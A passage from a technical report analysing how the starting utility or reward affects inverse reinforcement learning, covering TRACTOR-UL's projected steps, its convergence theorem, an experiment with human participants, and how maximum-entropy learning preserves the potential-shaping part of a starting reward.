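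With α = 20, a single step from the linear utility gives U(1) = 5 and U(1.5) = −4.5. The closest utility that never decreases and respects the steepness limit has U(1) = U(1.5) = 1. The concave and convex starts also reach (1, 1) after one step, and all three runs stop there because this point satisfies the constraint. These two values now depend on the analyst's assumptions rather than on the start. They are equal because the utility may not decrease, and they equal 1 because that is the lowest U(1.5) the steepness limit allows. If the steepness limit L were 3, the linear start would reach (0.5, 0.5) instead. U(0.5) still differs across the three starts.

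When runs from different starting utilities agree, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the data determined the answer, because the runs may only have reached the same corner of the search set.

The nearest-point rule can also fail with small steps if there are several constraints. Suppose the same demonstrator, in a second environment, prefers a 60% chance of 2 (and otherwise nothing) to a sure 1.5. This requires U(1.5) ≤ 1.2. The linear utility violates both constraints, so the run moves along the sum of the two corrections, (0.2, −0.3) + (0, −1) = (0.2, −1.3). It satisfies the first constraint at about (1.023, 1.349), then moves straight down and stops at (1.023, 1.2).

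The nearest feasible utility is (1, 1.2). The extra 0.023 in U(1) remains from correcting the first constraint, which was unnecessary because lowering U(1.5) to 1.2 satisfies both constraints. In general, a run of small steps ends at the nearest point if every constraint that pushed the utility still holds with equality at the end. If the run moves past one of them, as it does here, it can end at a different point. A single environment with many alternative policies can produce the same effect.

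A finer grid changes the result in another way. With grid points 0.1 apart and L = 2, the algorithm again raises U(1) and lowers U(1.5) from the linear start. When U(1.5) reaches 1.4, it equals U(1.4) and is as far below U(1.6) as the steepness limit allows. Projection then has to move all three values together, which spreads the push on U(1.5) across them, so each moves a third as fast as U(1.5) did alone.

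The run ends with these values:

- U(1) = 1.086;
- U(1.4) = U(1.5) = 1.390;
- U(1.6) = 1.590.

Of the 19 grid values that can vary, 15 never move from the starting utility. The learned utility is a straight line with a bump at 1 and a flat stretch from 1.4 to 1.5. The flat stretch results from lowering one value and leaving most of the others alone, but a reader who saw only the final curve might mistake it for a trait of the demonstrator.

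The sharing also explains why Lazzati and Metelli found that small steps had little effect on their finer grid. A raw correction raises some values and lowers others nearby, and projection evens out much of this to keep the utility increasing and not too steep. Lazzati and Metelli therefore recommend larger steps.

### What averaging does to the start

The algorithm returns the average of its utilities, which can fit worse than the last one. With α = 0.1, the run from the linear utility on the coarse grid goes through (1, 1.5), (1.02, 1.47), (1.04, 1.44) and (1.06, 1.41), then reaches the feasible set at (1.08, 1.38) and stays there. If T = 10, the algorithm averages the first four points and six copies of the last. The result is (1.06, 1.41), which is outside the feasible set, with a non-compatibility of 0.011. If T = 100, the average is about (1.078, 1.383), which is just inside.

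Averaging preserves the part of the starting utility that the corrections do not change. All ten utilities in the shorter run satisfy 3U(1) + 2U(1.5) = 6, so their average does too. A longer run gives less weight to the early, poorly fitting utilities, but it preserves the same part of the start. Averaging runs from different starts would blend their starting shapes, but the algorithm makes only one run.

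The algorithm averages utilities because individual steps may not improve the fit. Non-compatibility has kinks where the best policy changes, and at a kink the algorithm uses a subgradient, the slope for one of the policies tied for best. As Orabona points out in the textbook *Online Learning* (2019), moving against a subgradient doesn't always lead towards a minimum. The utility can jump back and forth across a kink, and averaging smooths this out. Averaging can't make the fit worse on balance because non-compatibility is convex, which means the value for an average of utilities is never higher than the average of their values.

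### What Theorem 5.2 guarantees

Lazzati and Metelli's Theorem 5.2 states how long the algorithm has to run. Let N be the number of environments and H the horizon, which is also the largest possible return because each reward is at most 1. The theorem requires enough data, an exact projection, and a true utility of the demonstrator that lies in the search set. Then a number of iterations of the order of

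T ≈ N⁴ H⁴ L² / ε⁴

gives a learned utility whose non-compatibility, added up over all environments, is at most ε with high probability. The analyst can fill in the values between grid points in any way that never decreases and respects the steepness limit. Halving ε multiplies the number of iterations by 16, and so does doubling the number of environments. The number of recorded runs needed from the demonstrator grows at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

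The proof shows what becomes of the starting utility. Ignoring estimation errors, let V be any utility in the search set. A step and its projection satisfy

‖U_{t+1} − V‖² ≤ ‖U_t − V‖² − 2α g_t·(U_t − V) + α²‖g_t‖²

where g_t·U means the sum of g_t(y)U(y) over the grid. Adding this up over all T steps cancels the intermediate distances. If B is the largest possible length of g_t, what remains is

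Σ_t g_t·U_t ≤ Σ_t g_t·V + ‖U_0 − V‖²/(2α) + αTB²/2

The left side is the total non-compatibility of all the utilities used. Let V be the demonstrator's true utility. No policy does better than the demonstrator under V, so g_t·V is never positive, and we can drop the first term on the right.

The starting utility appears only in ‖U_0 − V‖, its distance from the true utility. The analyst doesn't know this distance, so the proof replaces it with D, an upper bound on the distance between any two utilities in the search set. *Minimax Optimal Online Stochastic Learning for Sequences of Convex Functions* (2019) uses the same substitution to obtain the term D²/(2α). Choosing α = D/(B√T) then makes the two remaining terms add up to DB√T, the form that *Optimized projection-free algorithms for online learning* (2025) derives for the general method. Dividing by T gives

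C(Û) ≤ DB/√T

This goes to zero as T grows, whatever the starting utility. The theorem states that suitable values exist for several quantities, including the starting utility, but the proof doesn't require a particular starting utility. Zinkevich proved the underlying bound in 2003, and the version in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) allows any first point in the set.

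At the proof's step size, even starting exactly at the true utility only halves the bound, because it removes one of two equal terms. Lazzati and Metelli also set D very conservatively, at H√(d − 2) for a grid of d points. This is the distance between a utility that is 0 at every return below the top and one that is H at every return above zero. On a fine grid, the steepness limit rules out both. On the five-point grid above, D is 3.46, while the three starts were between 0.10 and 0.14 from the nearest feasible utility.

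In the two-lottery problem, N⁴H⁴L² equals 64, so the worst-case bound requires 640,000 iterations for ε = 0.1, up to a constant factor. Yet all three starting utilities have a non-compatibility of 0.05 or less, so an algorithm that returned them unchanged would meet this target. All three miss the target only if ε is below about 0.037, and ε = 0.03 requires 79 million iterations. The run with α = 0.1 reached the feasible set in four iterations. Worst-case bounds are often this loose, and this one is mainly useful for showing that a poor starting utility can't make the method fail.

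### What the theorem leaves open

A small non-compatibility doesn't mean that the learned utility is near the demonstrator's true one. The proof uses only one property of the true utility, that the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal under it. Every utility in the feasible set has this property, so the same proof works for any of them that is also in the search set.

While the current utility U_t doesn't fit the data, g_t·(U_t − V) is positive for every feasible V in the search set. With exact data and small enough steps, each step therefore moves the utility closer to every feasible utility, including the true one, so the learned utility is no further from the true one than the starting utility was.

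However, the learned utility may be barely closer to the true utility than the starting one was. Suppose the true values are U(1) = 0.6 and U(1.5) = 1.05, which satisfy the constraint. The run from √(2G) starts 1.062 away from this point and ends 1.056 away. The demonstrator would take the coin flip between 0 and 2 over a sure 1, but the learned utility predicts the opposite.

Similar guarantees are common for reward functions. In *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024) apply the same kind of projected step to the weights of a reward function, assuming a soft-optimal demonstrator. To save computation, they improve the policy by one step per iteration instead of solving the whole decision problem. They prove that a number of samples proportional to 1/ε² is enough to learn a reward under which the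 demonstrator's policy is within ε of optimal. With a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁴, the best policy for the learned reward is also close to the demonstrator's policy. Both results concern behaviour in the demonstrator's environment, and neither bounds how far the learned reward is from the true one.

Renard and colleagues also cover the case where no reward in their search set explains the demonstrator perfectly. Their bound then has an extra term, equal to the smallest misfit of any reward in the set. The proof of Theorem 5.2 extends in the same way if V is the best-fitting utility, because g_t·V is at most the non-compatibility of V. This matters for human demonstrators, whose choices may not maximise any expected utility.

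Even a learned utility that fits perfectly can lead to serious mistakes when someone uses it to act on the demonstrator's behalf. Lazzati and Metelli prove this with a choice between a sure return of 0.5, a 9% chance of 1 (and otherwise nothing), and nothing at all. The demonstrator takes the sure 0.5. One utility in the feasible set has U(0.5) = 0.1 and U(1) = 1.11, so the sure return and the gamble tie at 0.1. Another has U(0.5) = 1.099 and U(1) = 1.1, so the gamble is worth only 0.099. If an algorithm returned the first utility, an assistant could optimally take the gamble. If the demonstrator's true utility were the second, that choice would reduce their expected utility by 1, on a scale from 0 to 2.

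## An experiment with three starting utilities

Lazzati and Metelli also tried TRACTOR-UL on the answers of the 15 lab members mentioned earlier. For one of them, they compared runs from three different starting utilities.

### The money game

The lab members answered questions about a game with four levels (low, medium, high and top) that lasts five steps. A player starts at the medium level and at each step chooses one of three actions, which we can call staying, climbing and cashing in:

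| Action | Low | Medium | High | Top | Effect on the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | €0 | €30 | €100 | €500 | None |
| Climb | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 | One level up with probability 1/3 |
| Cash in | €0 | €60 | €200 | €1,000 | One level down with probability 1/5 |

A player who always stays is guaranteed 150 euros. The best possible average, found by working backwards from the last step, is about 797 euros. To get it, a player has to climb from the start and keep climbing until they reach the top or have only one or two steps left. This plan is risky because the first three climbs all fail about 30% of the time, and the player then earns at most 120 euros.

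The participants knew all the payments and probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli asked them what they would do at many combinations of level, step and money collected so far, so the data are stated intentions rather than observed play. They then simulated each person's policy 10,000 times to estimate how often it produces each return. Returns are measured in thousands of euros, on a scale from 0 to 5, with U(0) = 0 and U(5) = 5.

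The experiment used participant 10, chosen arbitrarily. Each run of the algorithm started from one of three utilities: the concave √(5G), the linear G or the convex G²/5, where G is the return. Runs lasted 70 iterations, with 10,000 simulated games for each return distribution and a slope limit of 10. The step sizes were 0.01, 0.5, 5, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and each combination of starting utility and step size was repeated with five random seeds.

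### What "shape" and "location" can mean

With a step size of 100, Lazzati and Metelli found the starting utility "rather irrelevant for the shape" of the learned one, but relevant to its "location". They plot the learned curves but do not define "shape" or "location", or measure how far apart the curves are.

The location may be the height of the middle part of the curve. It can't be a vertical shift of the whole curve, because the scale fixes both ends. Lazzati and Metelli mention a plateau between returns of 1 and 3, and curves with similar plateaus at different heights would fit their description. For example, if we flatten each starting utility between 1 and 3 at its average height over that range, the plateau is at 3.1 for the concave start, 2.0 for the linear one and 0.9 for the convex one.

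If location means the height of the curve, even unlimited data from this game could not have determined it. Getting to the top level takes at least two steps, so a player can cash in there at most three times, and no run pays more than 3,000 euros. The fixed value U(5) = 5 therefore belongs to a return that never occurs. If we halve any utility function's values at returns from 0 to 3 and let it rise more steeply from there to 5, every policy's expected utility halves, so the best policies are still the best.

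Even if the three learned utilities have the same shape in this sense, the height of the plateau can change what they predict about other choices, such as whether the person would take a large risk. Suppose participant 10 can have a sure 1,000 euros or a coin flip between nothing and 5,000 euros. The coin flip has an expected utility of 2.5. A plateau at 3.1 predicts that they take the sure 1,000 euros, while plateaus at 2.0 and 0.9 predict the coin flip.

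The loose scale also makes a low non-compatibility less informative, because the algorithm can reduce it partly by lowering the curve. In the extreme case, the utility is zero up to 3,000 euros and then rises to 5. TRACTOR-UL's search set includes this function, whose non-compatibility is zero for all 15 participants because it gives every policy a value of zero.

The plateau more likely comes from the rule that the utility may not decrease than from participant 10 being indifferent between winning 1,000 euros and 3,000. Participant 10 plays cautiously and often ends up with around 500 euros. The best policy for the concave start more often wins 1,000 euros or more, but it also often ends with 300 or less. The algorithm therefore raises the utility of returns around 500 euros and lowers the utility of large returns, until projection keeps the utility of large returns from falling below that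 of smaller ones. Lazzati and Metelli note that the plateau lies on the boundary of the search set. The same boundary applies to all three starts, so some of the agreement in shape may come from the search set and not from participant 10.

### Why a step size of 100 worked best

When Lazzati and Metelli started from the convex utility, step sizes of 0.01, 0.5 and 5 barely changed the utility or its non-compatibility. A step size of 100 gave the best results, and 10,000 was too large.

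With the smallest step size, the runs would have ended close to where they began, whatever participant 10 had answered. The rewards fall exactly on the grid of returns, so the grid points are at most 10 euros apart and the utility is a list of at least 501 numbers. The linear and convex starts are at least 20 apart in Euclidean distance. One iteration moves the list by at most √2 times the step size, because two return distributions can't differ by more than √2 and projection doesn't lengthen the move. Seventy iterations with a step size of 0.01 therefore move the utility by less than 1 in total.

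The other results occur because projection evens out small corrections on a fine grid. Lazzati and Metelli found that, in a single iteration from the concave start, step sizes below 5 leave the best policy unchanged, so the next iteration repeats the same correction. At a step size of 5 the utility changes slightly, and at 100 it changes enough to alter the returns of the best policy. They also point out that some utilities that fit participant 10 lie on the boundary of the search set, which large steps reach sooner.

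However, this comparison ran every step size for the same 70 iterations, so it doesn't separate the effect of step size from the effect of the steps' total. The steps add up to 350 at a step size of 5 and to 7,000 at a step size of 100. Testing whether smaller steps lead to a different utility would require running them at least 20 times as long. The results for small steps mainly show that when a run stops too early, the analyst gets back something close to their own first guess.

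Theorem 5.2 doesn't help much in choosing the step size here. For a 10-euro grid and 70 iterations, the formula in its proof gives a step size of about 6.7. The corresponding bound on non-compatibility is about 27, even without estimation error. Non-compatibility can't exceed 5 in this game, so the theorem guarantees nothing after only 70 iterations.

The best step size also varies from problem to problem. Lazzati and Metelli ran five simulations on randomly generated environments. Three had 20, 100 and 1,000 states, and the other two combined 5 and 20 environments. The simulated demonstrators followed, with some noise, the best policy for an S-shaped utility, which is convex for small returns and concave for large ones. The best step size was 1, compared with 100 for participant 10. Corrections from several environments add up and make each step larger, but this can't fully explain the difference,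 because they report the same best step size for the simulations that varied the number of states. An analyst who reuses a step size from another problem could easily overshoot or barely move from the start.

The simulations would be a good place to test the effect of the starting utility, because the demonstrators' true utility is known. One could run the algorithm from several starts and measure how far each learned utility is from the true one. Lazzati and Metelli report only how non-compatibility changes over the iterations.

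### Participants whose choices fit every start

Lazzati and Metelli also calculated how well fixed utilities fit all 15 participants, without running TRACTOR-UL. They used relative non-compatibility, the share of the best attainable expected utility that the person gives up:

(J*(U) − J^E(U)) / J*(U)

Halving the curve no longer makes a difference, because the factor cancels. The table gives the results in percent for four participants and the average over all 15. The last row uses a separate measurement of each person's utility, explained below.

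| Utility function | Participant 4 | Participant 9 | Participant 10 | Participant 11 | Average of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(5G) | 1 | 1 | 25 | 1 | 13 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 56 | 1 | 28 |
| G²/5 | 1 | 1 | 88 | 1 | 45 |
| Elicited by standard gambles | 0 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 22 |

None of the three starting utilities fits participant 10 well. Under the linear utility, for example, this person earns about 350 euros on average, 56% less than the best possible average of 797 euros. In all three runs, the utility had to change considerably to fit the data.

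By contrast, all three starting utilities already have a misfit of only about 1% for participants 4, 9 and 11, so these participants' play is nearly ideal for a risk-averse, a risk-neutral and a risk-seeking player. An analyst who tolerates a misfit of 1% could accept any of the three starts unchanged. The learned utility should therefore depend more on the start for these participants than for participant 10. Lazzati and Metelli do not report this comparison, and the outcome isn't certain. TRACTOR-UL doesn't stop when the fit is good enough, and with a step size of 100 even small differences in frequencies can change the learned utility.

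The finding about shape and location therefore comes from one participant in one environment, and that participant's choices happened to conflict with every start. The five seeds vary only the simulation noise. The three starts are also quite similar, since each is a smooth curve proportional to a power of the return. None has a kink or a flat stretch, so the experiment can't show whether the algorithm would remove such a feature. Above 3,000 euros, only projection can change the utility, so the starting values could remain there, as at the unpaid return in the two-lottery example.

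Replacing the linear utility with the square root reduces the average misfit from 28% to 13%. This may be because most participants are risk-averse, but some of the reduction would appear even if risk played no part. Suppose a player takes a sure 200 euros when a sure 800 is available. This mistake loses the player 75% of the attainable utility if U is linear, 50% under the square root and 94% under the convex utility. A concave utility makes most shortfalls look smaller. For all 12 participants outside the group that fits everything, the square root has the lowest misfit of the three utilities and the convex utility the highest, as we would expect if this effect were large. So the lower misfit is not a strong reason to prefer the square root as a starting utility.

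### Comparison with standard gambles

The elicited utilities come from the standard gamble, a common method of measuring a person's utility function with direct questions. Lazzati and Metelli asked each participant to compare a sure amount x with a gamble that pays 5,000 euros with probability p and otherwise nothing, and to name the p at which the two are equally good. If we set U(0) = 0 and U(5,000) = 1, the gamble's expected utility is p, so p is also the utility of x. Lazzati and Metelli asked about eight amounts between 10 and 2,000 euros and joined the results with straight lines.

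On average, people's elicited utilities fit their play worse than the square root does (a misfit of 22% against 13%), although one would expect a person's own utility to fit better than a fixed formula. The square root fits better for 12 of the 15 participants in Lazzati and Metelli's table, although they write that it does so for all of them. The two tie for participant 11, and the elicited utility fits slightly better for participant 4 and far better for participant 10, where its misfit is 2% instead of 25%. Participant 10's elicited utility is therefore a natural benchmark for the three utilities that TRACTOR-UL learned from that participant. It would also have made a good fourth starting utility, since it contains information about the person that the game does not provide.

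Lazzati and Metelli suggest two reasons for the poor average result. People may be unable to apply their attitude towards a single gamble in a five-step game, and the square root may happen to suit this simple game but do worse elsewhere.

The standard gamble could also be at fault. In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) studied its use in measuring how people value states of health. They found considerable loss aversion, where people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and probability weighting, where people treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. If a participant in the money study treats a 10% chance as if it were 20%, they will name 10% for an amount whose utility is 0.2, and the method will record half the correct value. *Debiasing or regularisation?* describes a proposed correction in which researchers estimate these distortions together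 with the utility function, then keep only the utility function. Lazzati and Metelli use the participants' answers without correcting them.

If the aim is only to imitate participant 10 in the same game, we don't need to choose a utility function. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, train a policy to produce each return about as often as the demonstrator does. They prove that some policy can match the demonstrator's return distribution exactly using only the state, the step and the reward collected so far. The method has no starting utility, so its result can't depend on one. But it produces a policy for this game, which doesn't tell us whether participant 10 would prefer a sure 1,000 euros to a coin flip for 5,000.

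## The part of a starting reward that entropy-based learning never changes

TRACTOR-UL keeps the part of the starting utility that its corrections don't change, and we had to work out that part separately for each problem. But when the task is to learn a reward function from a soft-optimal demonstrator, plain gradient ascent never changes the potential-shaping part of the starting reward in any environment. With exact data, the run ends at the reward closest to the starting one among those consistent with the data.

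### The objective and its gradient

Gleave and Toyer present a version of maximum-entropy reward learning in which the observer first looks for the most random policy that matches certain discounted totals of the demonstrator's behaviour, such as the occupancy of each state and action. Solving this problem produces a weight for each total, called a Lagrange multiplier. These weights can serve as a reward function because the chosen policy is soft-optimal for them.

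Gleave and Toyer introduce the entropy principle as a way to break ties between rewards. It rules out a reward of zero everywhere, unless the demonstrator acts completely at random. But it selects a policy, so it can't distinguish a reward from its shaped versions.

Write η^E for the demonstrator's occupancies and V_r(s₀) for the soft value of the starting state, which is the most that any policy can attain in expected reward plus entropy bonus when the reward is r. The observer maximises

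L(r) = Σ_{s,a} η^E(s, a) r(s, a) − V_r(s₀)

Up to a constant, this is the negative of the soft-optimal counterpart of non-compatibility. For runs of a fixed length, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the demonstrator's loss under r equals the bonus weight α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of runs produced by the demonstrator and by the soft-optimal policy. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero only if they are the same.

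L is concave if the reward is a table with one number for each state and action. For any fixed policy, expected reward plus entropy is a linear function of the table plus a constant. V_r(s₀) is the maximum of these functions over all policies, so it is convex, and subtracting it gives a concave function. Any local maximum of L is therefore a global maximum.

Now raise r(s, a) slightly. The first term of L grows at the rate η^E(s, a). V_r(s₀) grows at the rate at which the current soft-optimal policy visits s and takes a, which we can write η_r(s, a). The policy also shifts a little, but it was already the best one for r, so the shift has no first-order effect. The gradient is therefore the difference between the two occupancies, and each step of gradient ascent, with step size κ, adds a multiple of it:

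r_{k+1} = r_k + κ ( η^E − η_{r_k} )

If the demonstrator does something more often than the learner's current policy does, the reward for doing it goes up. TRACTOR-UL applies the same rule to the frequencies of returns.

### Why the corrections contain no shaping

Let u be any shaping reward, with potential Φ. The telescoping sum from the discussion of shaping gives every policy π the same total:

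Σ_{s,a} η^π(s, a) u(s, a) = −Φ(s₀)

The demonstrator follows one policy and the learner another, so subtracting their totals gives

Σ_{s,a} ( η^E(s, a) − η_r(s, a) ) u(s, a) = −Φ(s₀) + Φ(s₀) = 0

The correction is therefore orthogonal (perpendicular) to every shaping reward. The proof doesn't assume that the learner's policy is optimal, so the result also holds for methods that only partly solve the decision problem between reward updates.

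We can split any starting reward into a shaping part and a part orthogonal to all shaping. Each correction changes only the orthogonal part, so the shaping part stays the same however long learning runs.

Suppose every state is reachable and the demonstrator takes every action with positive probability. The consistent rewards are then the true reward plus any shaping, and gradient ascent with a small enough step converges to one of them, r_∞. Any other consistent reward has the form r_∞ + u. Since r_∞ − r₀ is orthogonal to u, Pythagoras's theorem gives

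‖r_∞ + u − r₀‖² = ‖r_∞ − r₀‖² + ‖u‖²

So r_∞ is the consistent reward nearest to the starting reward. Unlike in TRACTOR-UL, if the run converges, the step size doesn't affect where it ends, because a soft-optimal demonstrator's choices give equations that the reward must satisfy.

Both conditions matter. An unreachable state has an occupancy of zero under every policy, so its rewards keep their starting values. If the demonstrator never takes some action, no finite reward reproduces the behaviour exactly. For a commuter who changes trains every morning, the learned advantage of changing keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of learning steps. The shaping part of the starting reward remains but becomes small relative to the rest.

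How much of the starting reward learning leaves unchanged depends on the number of actions. With three actions in each state, shaping accounts for a third of the independent directions in the reward table. If the observer draws the starting rewards independently from the same distribution centred on zero, a third of their squared length remains on average. With four actions, both fractions are a quarter.

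Random starts are common in experiments. In *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2020) studied whether the order of demonstrations affects how fast a maximum-entropy learner improves. They repeated each condition about 200 times, with random starting weights between −1 and 1, because how much an order helps depends on the start. Their main measure of error was the distance between the learner's and the demonstrator's feature totals. Two runs could both reach zero error on this measure and still learn rewards that differ by the shaping parts of their starts.

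The argument carries over to rewards of the form r = θ·φ(s, a), where φ lists fixed features of a state and action and θ gives their weights. Neural networks need separate treatment because their features change during training. For the linear form, the gradient is the difference in feature totals. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the objective is flat in exactly the directions of θ that leave the soft-optimal runs unchanged. These directions are the same at every value of θ, so they stay the same throughout training. If there are no such directions, θ is unique and doesn't depend on the starting reward.

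Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, prove a similar result for very large populations in which each agent responds to what the others do on average. Besides the reward weights, their method adjusts two lists of multipliers, which keep the population's distribution over states steady. Adding a constant to every multiplier in either list changes nothing observable, so they require each list to sum to zero. Their Lemma 22 shows that if both lists sum to zero at the start, they still do after every step of gradient descent, because the gradient is orthogonal to constant shifts. If the features and transitions vary enough, the run converges to the only solution whose lists sum to zero. These shifts are the flat directions here, and they form a much smaller family than potential shaping, but the mechanism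 is the same. By the same reasoning, lists that started with other sums would keep those sums.

### A two-state example

The smallest interesting case has two states, A and B, and two actions, staying in the current state and switching to the other. The numbers here were calculated for this report, not taken from the papers. The discount factor is 0.5, the bonus weight is α = 1, and runs begin in A. The true reward is 1 for staying in B and 0 otherwise. A soft-optimal demonstrator then switches out of A 58.6% of the time and stays in B 79.4% of the time.

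A learner that starts from a reward of zero everywhere begins by choosing at random. This gives the first correction:

| Action | Demonstrator's occupancy | Learner's occupancy | Difference | A shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.557 | 0.750 | −0.193 | −1 |
| Switch from A | 0.789 | 0.750 | +0.039 | −2 |
| Stay in B | 0.519 | 0.250 | +0.269 | 0 |
| Switch from B | 0.135 | 0.250 | −0.115 | +1 |

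The last column is the shaping reward for a potential Φ of 2 in A and 0 in B. Multiplying it by either column of occupancies and summing gives −2, which is −Φ(A). Doing the same with the differences between the two occupancy columns therefore gives zero, up to rounding.

Write the reward as four numbers in the order of the table, r₁ to r₄. The behaviour determines two combinations of them:

- r₂ + r₃ − 2r₁ = 1, because switching to B and remaining there is worth 1 more than remaining in A;
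- 2r₃ − r₁ − r₄ = 2, because remaining in B is worth 2 more than switching to A and remaining there.

The starting reward determines two other combinations, r₁ + 2r₂ − r₄ and r₂ − r₃ − 2r₄, because gradient ascent leaves them at their initial values. If the observer starts with a reward of zero everywhere, both equal 0, and solving the four equations gives (−0.2, −0.1, 0.7, −0.4). If the observer instead starts with a reward of 1 for staying in A, r₁ + 2r₂ − r₄ equals 1 and the solution is (0.1, 0.3, 0.9, −0.3).

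Both learned rewards imply exactly the demonstrator's behaviour, as does the true reward, but neither makes it obvious that the demonstrator cares only about staying in B. Starting from a reward of zero produces a penalty for switching out of B that is more than half as large as the reward for staying there, although the true reward contains no such penalty.

### The same rewards in a changed environment

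Gleave and Toyer write that differences such as potential shaping may be ignored because they never change the optimal policy, which is true as long as the transitions stay the same. The learned table includes shaping terms that depend on where each action used to lead. If the actions start to lead somewhere else, these terms are no longer shaping and can change the optimal policy.

Suppose that both actions in A now lead to the same state. The future is the same either way, so only the immediate rewards in A matter:

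| Starting reward | Stay in A | Switch from A | Stay in B | Switch from B | Preference for switching in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| (−3, 0, 0, 0) | −1.1 | −1.3 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The demonstrator would be indifferent between switching and staying, but the first two learned rewards favour switching and the third favours staying. Each unit added to the starting reward for staying in A raises the learned preference for switching by 0.1, so a starting value of −1 would correctly give indifference, but only by luck.

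These preferences have only a slight effect on a soft-optimal agent, which switches 55% of the time when its preference for switching is 0.2. An agent that maximises expected reward without a bonus would switch every time. It loses nothing by doing so here, because the true reward is the same either way.

A different change to the environment makes the starting reward harmful. Suppose the switch in A is broken, so that switching leaves the agent in A, while staying in A now moves it to B one time in five. Under the true reward, the agent should keep choosing "stay" until it reaches B. This is also optimal under the reward learned from the zero start. Under the reward learned from (1, 0, 0, 0), each attempt to switch earns 0.3, so always switching is worth 0.6 in the long run. Choosing "stay" once and then going back to switching is worth only 0.1 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.52. An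 agent that maximises this reward therefore never reaches B and earns a true return of 0, when it could have averaged one third. The observer can't detect this problem from the demonstrations, because both learned rewards fit them perfectly.

If the reward depended on the state actually reached and started at zero, the false preference for switching would double, even though shaping calculated from that state is harmless in every environment. In the original environment, switching from A never ends in A, so the learner would never correct the reward for that transition, which would keep its starting value of 0. The learned reward would then be −0.2 for staying in A and 0 for a switch that fails and leaves the agent in A.

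### Weight decay, limits and other optimisers

Weight decay shrinks every reward slightly at each step, multiplying it by 1 − κλ, where λ sets the strength of the decay. The corrections never restore the shaping part, so it decays exponentially. With κ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, it halves about every 690 steps. A long enough run therefore gives the same answer from every start.

However, this answer is still arbitrary. If λ is small, the answer is close to (−0.2, −0.1, 0.7, −0.4), the result of starting at zero without decay. The false preference for switching in A remains, except that every observer now makes the same mistake. A larger λ also shrinks the part of the reward that the data determine, which makes the fit worse. After a short run, the learned reward still contains much of the starting reward.

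A limit on the size of the reward can also change the shaping part. After each step, Renard and colleagues move the weights to the nearest point where their absolute values sum to at most 1. In the two-state example, with a separate weight for each state and action, the true reward is the only consistent reward that satisfies this limit. This is because the true reward happens to have a single nonzero entry of exactly 1. Many consistent rewards would satisfy the limit if that entry were 0.5, and none would if it were 2.

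Whether the shaping part stays fixed also depends on the optimiser. Momentum, which adds past corrections to the present one, leaves it alone, because a sum of orthogonal corrections is still orthogonal. Adam, an optimiser widely used for neural networks, can change it, because it divides each coordinate's correction by the recent size of that coordinate's gradients. Its first step moves every coordinate by about the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. From the zero start with a step of 0.1, this gives (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1), so r₁ + 2r₂ − r₄ changes from 0 to 0.2, whereas plain gradient ascent would have left it at 0.

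Rescaling the coordinates by fixed amounts can reverse which action the learned reward favours in the changed environment. Suppose the learning rate for the reward for switching from B is a tenth of the rate for the other three. From a zero start, the run then ends at about (−0.15, −0.20, 0.90, −0.05). This reward fits the demonstrations perfectly, but in the changed environment it makes staying in A better by 0.05, while the reward learned by plain gradient ascent from the same start makes switching better by 0.1. With a fixed rescaling, the run still ends at the nearest consistent reward, but under a different measure of distance. Adam's scaling changes during the run, so in general there may be no such simple description of where it ends.

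### Sampling error

So far the observer has known the demonstrator's occupancies, η^E, exactly. With a finite record, the usual method, moment matching, replaces η^E with the observed frequencies. Gleave and Toyer warn that a finite sample might not exactly follow the transition probabilities, but they consider the approximation reasonable for large datasets. It is reasonable for the policy, but even a small error can build up without limit in the shaping part of the reward.

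Suppose the commuter who changes trains on 73 of 100 mornings is lucky and catches the connection on 60 of them, when the average would be 58.4. When the learner's policy also changes trains 73% of the time, the corrections for the two choices at home are zero. But the run can't stop there, because boarding on time still has a correction of +0.016 and boarding late has one of −0.016.

In the model, a shaping reward has the same total under every policy, but its total in the lucky record is slightly different. L therefore rises at a constant rate in some shaping direction and has no maximum. The learner's policy settles at changing trains on 73.4% of mornings, but the reward keeps moving. By the time the step sizes add up to 1,000, the drift has raised the reward for boarding on time by about 13 minutes' worth and lowered the reward for boarding late by about 17. This happens only because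 the commuter caught the connection slightly more often than expected, but an observer might conclude that they dread missing it. If they had caught it less often than expected, the drift would have gone the other way.

A hundred times as much data typically makes the drift ten times slower, so a run ten times as long drifts just as far. The problem won't show up as a poor fit, because shaping doesn't affect behaviour.

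Cutting demonstrations short has a similar effect, even in a deterministic environment. Renard and colleagues use demonstrations of a fixed length H, which leaves a term γ^H Φ(s_H) that the telescoping sum doesn't cancel. The factor γ^H is about 0.001 when γ = 0.5 and H = 10, but about 0.37 when γ = 0.99 and H = 100. The shortened demonstrations also contain less total occupancy than the learner's runs, so without a limit on the weights the rewards would drift downwards overall.

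The drift disappears if the observer maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices, which is the probability that the soft-optimal policy gives to the actions the demonstrator took in the states it was in. Shaping doesn't change this policy, so it doesn't change the likelihood of any record. The gradient is therefore orthogonal to shaping for every sample, and learning leaves the shaping part of the starting reward exactly as it was. If the learner changes trains with probability p, the commuter's corrections are proportional to 0.73 − p for setting out, 0.8(0.73 − p) for boarding on time, 0.2(0.73 − p) for boarding late and −(0.73 − p) for the direct train. All four are zero once p reaches 73%, whatever the commuter's luck at the interchange.

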